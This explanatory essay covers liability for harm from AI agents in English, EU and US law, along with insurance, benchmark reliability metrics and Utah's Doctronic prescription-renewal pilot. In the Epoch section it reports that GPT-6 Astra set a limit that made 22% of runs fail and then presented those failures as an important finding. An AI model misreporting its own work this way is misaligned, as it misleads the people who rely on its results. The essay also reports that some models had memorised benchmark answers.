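The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of who is liable under existing English law. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement in consultation with experts including Abbott. It does not bind courts, but judges are likely to consult it because few cases about AI have reached court.

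AI has no legal personality, so a claimant has to find a person or organisation to sue. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in most real examples the cause of harm is someone's decision to use AI, or sometimes not to use it. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that contracts will usually settle who pays among the companies that build, supply and use a system. Where no contract applies, the main route is a negligence claim.

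The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement applies the single-case test to professionals. Reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", as quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable system, not understanding its limits or failing to check its output properly. In each case, the court examines what the professional did with the AI, so the AI's own decision matters only indirectly.

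An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence, as the health authority was in Wilsher. But it can't be liable in this way for software, which is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong. If an AI agent had misread Martin Wilsher's X-ray, and no employee had been careless in using the agent, his family would have needed another basis for their claim.

Hospitals owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, which they cannot avoid by giving the work to someone else. An NHS trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool, although it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the trust is likely to be liable even if its decision to allow the AI was not negligent. The taskforce added the subject of non-delegable duties after consulting on a draft, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof*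 (2026).

The clients of an accountant or private doctor may be less well protected. If a clinician reasonably relied on an AI that turned out to be wrong, Clyde & Co expect the defence to argue that nobody breached a duty, and the patient may have to pursue the developer instead. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

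Whether an error was foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly a court defines an act of the same kind. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would ignore this woman's drug warning, but everyone in the field knows that language models sometimes overlook plain facts. Most strange errors are foreseeable under a broad definition, but hardly any are under a narrow one.

The developer of a narrow application is more exposed to liability than the developer of the general-purpose model inside it. Whittaker reports that the model's developer is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. A company that keeps updating its software may take on a duty to the people who use it, which A&O Shearman lists among the statement's more surprising conclusions.

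Claimants must also prove that the error caused their loss, which can be difficult when nobody knows why a system gave a particular answer. Experts may be able to run the system again with different inputs and see what changes, a method that Mills & Reeve describe. This works only if someone has kept the original inputs and the same version of the software. Where several parties contributed to the harm, a court may accept proof that one of them contributed materially to it.

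### Liability for not using AI

A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the taskforce's examples, which include a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who doesn't tell a client that AI could help search a large collection of documents.

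This takes English law some way toward Abbott's reasonable computer without new legislation. It also gives the overall record a place in the single-case test, because the system's results across many patients make it unreasonable for the radiologist to ignore the system. But the radiologist can't tell from those results whether to believe the system about a particular scan. If the two disagree, the court will still ask what a competent radiologist would have done with that patient. A radiologist who has a good reason not to use the system may also have a defence, if a responsible body of radiologists would agree and their view has a logical basis.

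### What the UK regulators cover

The taskforce's statement is about compensation after harm. British regulators have separate powers over the companies that sell agents. Four of them, the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of firms that bring such agents to market. None of the four regulates medical treatment, so their work is more relevant to an agent that shops or manages money for a consumer than to one that renews prescriptions.

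### American doctors and the nearest human

American health systems are usually responsible for harm from AI tools today, but doctors worry that they will be blamed for decisions they did not make and could not have checked.

Koopman and Widen describe this danger using the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Their example is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had reportedly been distracted by her phone. Investigators also found that Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that the car's automatic emergency braking was off, and that the company had a poor safety culture. The driver received probation after a plea deal, while Uber settled with the victim's family and did not face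 criminal charges.

In October, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, proposed a framework that divides liability for clinical AI among doctors, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Tanner explains that the AMA thinks responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Under this principle, the developer will often be responsible when an agent makes a strange error inside an otherwise sound system, while a hospital will be responsible if it uses the agent on patients it was never meant for.

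The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which require one party to cover another's losses. A software company with enough bargaining power can use such a clause to pass its liability to a hospital. A law that made developers liable would achieve little if their contracts shifted the costs back to hospitals.

*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. Such laws would be fair to a doctor who had no realistic chance to catch the error. But if they protected doctors without making anyone else liable, patients would bear the loss. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the law still has essential gaps, especially for the developers of AI models. Utah, where Doctronic is testing its prescription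 agent, is considering shared liability.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union is making it easier to sue companies that make AI. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. English law still has a narrower rule. Strict liability there covers tangible goods, so it may apply to an X-ray machine with AI inside but probably not to a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

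Under the directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a company doesn't comply or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. They must also presume a defect, or that it caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

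The woman with the drug warning would have a strong claim under these rules. She could argue that patients are entitled to expect an agent to notice a warning at the top of the file, however well it performs on average. The 19 other patients would find it harder to make a claim, because people may not be entitled to expect software to read every ambiguous test correctly.

The overall record can also help claimants. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of devices has a potential defect, a court can treat any device in the group as defective without proof that it would have failed. That case arose under the old directive, but patients may use the same argument against an agent version that has a known weakness.

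The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. Someone whose tax agent makes a costly mistake must therefore rely on contract or negligence. Businesses cannot claim under the directive. It also excludes services as such, so a company that uses its own agent to treat patients may argue that it provides a medical service rather than software. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring negligence claims, but dropped it.

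### Insuring an agent's mistakes

Malpractice insurance pays the legal costs and damages from negligence claims against a professional, up to a limit. Many policies cover only claims that patients make while the policy is in force, even if the error happened earlier. A patient who discovers a start-up's error after the company has closed may get nothing from the company or its insurer, unless the company bought extra cover for late claims.

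Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance for its service, according to Tanner. An ordinary policy might not cover such a service, because malpractice policies usually cover the work of licensed people and technology companies' policies often exclude bodily injury. The insurer therefore has to agree to cover the company for the agent's decisions, as it would cover a clinic for its doctors' decisions.

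Insurance turns liability for single cases into an average cost. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 renewals a year, one in 20,000 leads to a successful claim, and each claim costs $400,000. The insurer expects to pay five claims a year, or $2 million, so it must charge at least $20 per renewal, plus its own expenses and profit. A company whose agent makes fewer negligent errors should pay less, which gives the company a reason to prevent them even if the agent's average accuracy is already excellent.

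Insurers have no claims history from which to price cover for a new agent, and its errors may not be independent. Doctors at different clinics rarely make the same mistake on the same day. Koopman and Widen point out that one faulty update can affect every car in a fleet at once, and a faulty update to an agent can likewise affect every clinic that uses it. Insurers usually cap the total they will pay in a year, and some policies treat related claims as one, so a single fault that harms hundreds of patients could exhaust the cover.

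Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. An accountant whose policy contains such a clause could lose cover for a tax return because an agent prepared part of it.

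Many older insurance policies do not mention AI. Clyde & Co call this "silent AI" and advise insurers to state clearly what they cover, since otherwise the parties may not discover that they disagree until someone has been harmed. Professional policies also commonly exclude promises that go beyond reasonable care, so a tax company that guarantees accurate returns may need separate insurance for the guarantee.

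A newer type of policy covers the performance of the AI itself. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that the start-up Armilla had developed one with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but a single error would not be enough. A deployer with only this policy would have no cover for the woman's claim, because one disastrous renewal in 10,000 barely changes the AI's average accuracy.

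## What benchmark scores say about the next case

Average accuracy gives every case equal weight. A tester runs the agent once on each of n cases, scores each result y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and divides the total by n:

average accuracy = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

If the test cases are a random sample of the agent's future work, the share it gets right estimates its chance of getting a randomly chosen future case right. But its chance on a particular client's case may be far higher or lower.

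The score also counts all errors equally. Suppose two agents each score 98% on 100 prescription renewals. One agent's errors delay two refills by a day, while the other's put two patients in hospital. A tester can tell these agents apart by estimating the harm in each case in dollars and averaging the results. But an average can still hide a rare disaster, since a single $1 million loss in 10,000 cases averages $100 per case, the same as losing $100 every time.

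### Trying the same case again

An agent that runs on a language model may get a case right on one try and wrong on the next. Testers use two measures of repeated tries, which have confusingly similar names. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

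pass^k = p^k

| Chance of success on each try | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99.99% | 66% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

pass@k suits work in which someone can check several tries and keep a good one, as a programmer with reliable tests can. Nobody does this after a sign-off, so pass^k is more informative. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each renewal right, a patient who needs eight renewals has only about a 66% chance that all eight will be right.

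Since p is unknown, a tester runs each case m times and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 80%. The tester then averages the estimates over all cases.

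The 66% figure assumes that the agent has the same 95% chance on every case. If it instead always got the same 95% of cases right and the other 5% wrong, its average, pass@8 and pass^8 would all be 95%. Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports results for tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

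A small gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore means the agent's errors are concentrated in particular cases. The deployer may be able to find what those cases have in common and exclude them, as the accounting firm did with partnership returns. A large gap means many errors vary by chance from run to run. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers can expose some of these, but not an error the agent makes every time.

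### How many clean cases are enough

An agent that passes every test may still have a serious failure rate. Suppose it fails each case independently with probability r. Its chance of getting n cases in a row right is (1 − r)^n. To rule out a failure rate of r with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough cases that an agent this bad would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so:

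r ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. The same calculation gives the 222 million miles that a robotaxi fleet would have to drive without a death.

If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 cases to show the same 0.1%. The result can also mislead if a company tests many versions of an agent and publishes only the best. If 20 versions each fail on average once in 1,000 cases, about one of them will complete 3,000 cases without an error.

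The rule gives a bound for the mix of cases in the sample, not for each type of case. If partnership returns are 3% of a firm's work, a random sample needs about 100,000 returns to include 3,000 of them, so testing partnerships separately requires far fewer returns. Running the agent 100 times on each of 30 returns would teach the firm a lot about those returns but little about the next one.

### When the answer key is wrong

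All of this assumes that the tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. An agent reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes automated tests that the agent hasn't seen. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't. For example, one set of tests failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a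 name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set. An agent that correctly fixed every fault but could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. If an answer key rejects a share e of correct answers, a perfect agent scores 1 − e and looks the same as one that really fails that often. Even a key that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers would produce about 30 false failures in 3,000 cases. People would have to check the failures by hand before any agent could show a failure rate below 0.1% on that test.

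Checking failures won't reveal the opposite problem, tests that accept faulty code. OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so its audit was poorly suited to finding such tests. For sign-off, they are more dangerous than tests that reject correct code because they make an agent look safer than it is.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify, yet the model's written reasoning included both the setting and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI found that models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. A high score from such a model is weak evidence of how well it will handle code that wasn't in its training data.

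Other benchmarks have similar faults. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and rated three as flawed and only one as verified. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Measures built for reliability

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. One of its measures, worst-at-k, takes k answers to each question, keeps the lowest score, and averages these scores over all the questions. If four answers to a question score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their average is 0.725 but their worst-at-4 is 0.2. When answers can only be right or wrong, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k. With finer grades, it also shows how bad the worst answer was. Scores can only fall as k rises, so two models' results are comparable only if k is the same.

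Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and propose twelve metrics based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They group the metrics into four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
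- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how serious the violations are.

The outcome consistency of a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed and 0.36 if four do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the metric is designed to exclude accuracy. A deployer therefore needs to know both the consistency and the accuracy.

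The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, with low-severity violations counting as 0.25 and high-severity ones as 1. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four low-severity ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare, severe failures.

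The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and τ-bench, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks involving web research and file handling. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers who want refunds or new bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same instructions were reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

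The results on confidence matter most for escalation. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA the models did not get much better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse at it. An agent like that may report confidence that roughly matches its overall accuracy but does little to identify which answers are wrong.

These are trends across models on two benchmarks, which have too few tasks to certify any one agent. An agent that passed all 26 airline tasks could still fail about 11% of similar ones, by the rule of three.

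### How long a task an agent can handle

METR measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons are measured in the time a person would take, and the agent usually takes much less.

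In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the model's 80% horizon at three hours and six minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

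Even the 80% horizon allows one failure in five, far too many for an agent that signs off on consequential work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Under the formula, if an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is 3 hours, β is 1 and the 99% horizon would be 12 hours divided by 99, or about 7 minutes.

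That figure is only an illustration, since the curve may not hold for such short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that among tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, the time taken had almost no bearing on how hard the task was for AI. A deployer therefore can't assume that a five-minute job is safer to give an agent than a 25-minute one.

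METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

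### Marking AI like an employee

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace, and one attempt at each task without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that takes judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that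 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A reader who relied on the report without redoing the experiment could easily have believed that finding.

In the November study of newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record on that index.

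The results come from a few tasks at one research organisation, and a single attempt can't show whether a model would do as well again. The choice of tasks also makes AI look somewhat worse than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

### People are inconsistent too

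A doctor or accountant might also give different answers to the same case on different days, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect pass^8 only of agents. The law requires reasonable care from professionals, not perfect results. METR's human testers also failed some tasks, and METR calculates a task's length only from their successful attempts.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Claude with those testers by looking for the task length at which people start to do better. The figure in the title is absurdly large because Claude had roughly caught up with them. But the testers may not have had much incentive to succeed. If properly motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes. A claim that an agent is as reliable as people therefore depends heavily on which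 people were tested and how hard they tried. A test of unaided answers also leaves out that people at work can ask a colleague when they are unsure.

An average score is still the right guide for some decisions. If a clinic is choosing between two agents for the same renewals, and their errors do similar harm, the one that makes fewer errors will hurt fewer patients. The clinic should still allow for chance when comparing scores. The standard error of an average score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of cases. For a score of 80% on 500 cases, this is 1.8 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between agents tested on different cases is weak evidence that one is better.

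Scores also depend on how a test is run. Epoch AI ran a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on a set of science questions and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, although the model's reported score was 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in test settings. The clinic should therefore run both agents itself, on the same cases and with the same settings.

The clinic can then concentrate on the cases where the agents differ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 renewals, agent A is right on 40 that agent B gets wrong, and B is right on 15 that A gets wrong. The averages differ by 2.5 points, but if the agents were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about once in 1,000 tests. The clinic therefore has good reason to choose A. It should also examine the 15 cases that only B got right, because patients like those would be worse off with A.

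## Written limits on what an agent may sign

A clinic that has chosen an agent for prescription renewals has to decide which renewals the agent may sign. It can settle much of this in a written scope before the agent sees any patients. The scope lists the permitted drugs, and it might also exclude pregnant patients and require a kidney test from the past year. It can also include hard stops, which are conditions that immediately end the agent's part in a case, regardless of the rest of the file. For example, a patient who mentions chest pain goes straight to a doctor.

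Ordinary software can enforce many of these limits. A program that compares a drug's name with a list gives the same answer every time, while a language model may not. The limit also applies no matter how confident the agent is. Software enforcement works best when the condition is a recorded fact, such as the patient's age. A hard stop for suicidal thoughts is less dependable because a language model must first recognise them in what the patient writes.

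### Operating conditions for cars and eye cameras

Self-driving cars have a written scope called the "operational design domain", which sets out the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which engineers designed the system. In 2023, California let Mercedes-Benz offer Drive Pilot, which drives while the person behind the wheel looks away, but only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. When those conditions end, the car gives the driver ten seconds to take over and stops if the driver doesn't. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it must bring itself to a safe stop.

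A self-driving car can leave its permitted conditions mid-journey, when rain starts or the road changes, so its software has to keep checking. An agent that renews prescriptions also needs to keep checking, because a patient may not mention that she is pregnant until her last message. But the agent can stop more safely than a car can, because an unsigned renewal can usually wait for a doctor.

Retinal screening is the closest medical precedent. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the images are too poor to read, it gives no result. The FDA also excluded some patients from screening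 with the system, including pregnant women, whose eye disease can worsen quickly, and people who already had symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues tested the system in ten primary care clinics. It gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people whose diagnosis experts could establish. It caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). Of the 581 people who got a negative result, 25 (about 4%) had more than mild disease. That share would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the trial deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes. The image check removed the 33 people whom the system could not assess, but not the 25 whose disease the software missed in readable images.

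The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the system as LumineticsCore. The FDA has since cleared competitors, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The scope remains narrow, so a negative result for diabetic eye disease does not rule out glaucoma or a tumour.

### What Doctronic's AI may renew

Utah's regulatory sandbox temporarily exempts companies from particular state rules so they can test AI. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division agreed not to take action over the AI's renewals for 12 months as long as Doctronic followed the terms, but patients kept their right to sue.

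The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs in nine groups, including contraceptives, vitamins, and treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

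The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the state has since removed two of them, leaving 190. The two were flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills. Butalbital is a barbiturate, a type of sedative that can be addictive, so it was an odd choice for a list that the agreement describes as focusing on drugs with low abuse potential. A computer can apply a list perfectly and still approve the wrong drug if the list contains a mistake.

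Before any medical questions, the patient proves their identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. If it cannot, it tells the patient it is unable to help and gives them an email address for technical support. The software is abstaining rather than escalating, because no doctor receives the case.

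The system then checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the right blood tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case.

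The AI must escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, or when the patient may be having a complication from the drug. It must also escalate cases more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, but the agreement does not define those thresholds. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can send any renewal back to one. Anyone can check whether the AI has kept to the drug list, but it is much harder to check whether it has escalated every complex case, because the AI itself decides what is complex.

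Utah set more specific limits for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must pass the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. It may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

### When doctors stop checking first

Published accounts disagree about how long doctors must review the AI's work. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a first phase of 250 patients, while Deseret News (2026) reports 250 prescriptions in each of the nine drug groups. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

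Under the agreement as signed, phase one covers the first 250 patients, and a doctor reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. Phase two covers the next 1,000 patients, and doctors review every decision after the renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The 10% in Fierce Healthcare's account therefore fits phase three, not phase two. The state later changed the rule for leaving phase one, and each drug group now moves on separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the state approves.

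Requiring 250 cases in each group, rather than 250 spread over all nine, makes the test much stronger. An even spread would have given each group about 28 cases. By the rule of three, 28 cases without a serious error show only that the error rate is below about 10%, while 250 show that it is below about 1.2%. But some groups still contain very different drugs. Aspirin is in the same group as apixaban and rivaroxaban, powerful drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. If most of the 250 renewals were for aspirin, the group could pass with little evidence about the others.

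The agreement also requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. Legion's AI must exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000.

### The results so far

Doctronic's strongest evidence before the pilot was a 99% match with clinicians' treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. That result reassured its founders, but the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Neither figure measures how well the AI does the pilot's task of judging whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

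Fierce Healthcare reported the first results on renewals, which cover five months of phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors thought 69% of those escalations were justified.

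Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and neither doctor approved about 2 of those. Those 2 would probably have been missed escalations if the AI had been signing alone. It escalated the other 28, about 9 of them needlessly. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, which would reduce the needless escalations but could let more bad renewals through.

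The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it, and nobody checked for renewals that the first doctor had approved by mistake. Both doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could not easily tell what it had failed to ask. The Scottish consultant who approved Jean Graham's discharge by telephone was in much the same position.

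Even so, 91% may be a good result if doctors often disagree among themselves. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If that is typical, Legion's 98% could be hard for even a good doctor to reach.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later, less favourable data that Doctronic gave the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published it in October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. Both reviewing doctors objected to 13 renewals on safety grounds. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, both doctors objected to at least 2.2% of them, close to the 3% that neither doctor approved in the earlier results.

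If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of all 2,317 requests, the total would have been almost 1,700. The 72% figure probably left out people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug not on the list. A narrow scope can make an agent safer but still leave most people who try it without a renewal.

The low numbers also delay the point at which doctors can step back. With fewer than 600 prescriptions, at most two of the nine groups can have reached 250. Getting all nine there would take 2,250 prescriptions, or almost three years at this pace, even if requests were spread evenly across the groups. The pilot can run for at most three years, including both of the 12-month extensions that state law allows.

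These percentages all come from Doctronic's own data, and its own doctors did the reviews in the first five months. The company says it has had no adverse events. About three months in, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Since a doctor approves every renewal in phase one, these results reflect the AI and the doctors together and can't show what would have happened without the doctors.

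There is less independent evidence. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, although the state judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun such an evaluation, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures.

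### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. They objected on medical grounds that every refill requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the drug still works. They said patients who skip this review can spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, said officials had in effect told members they had no say.

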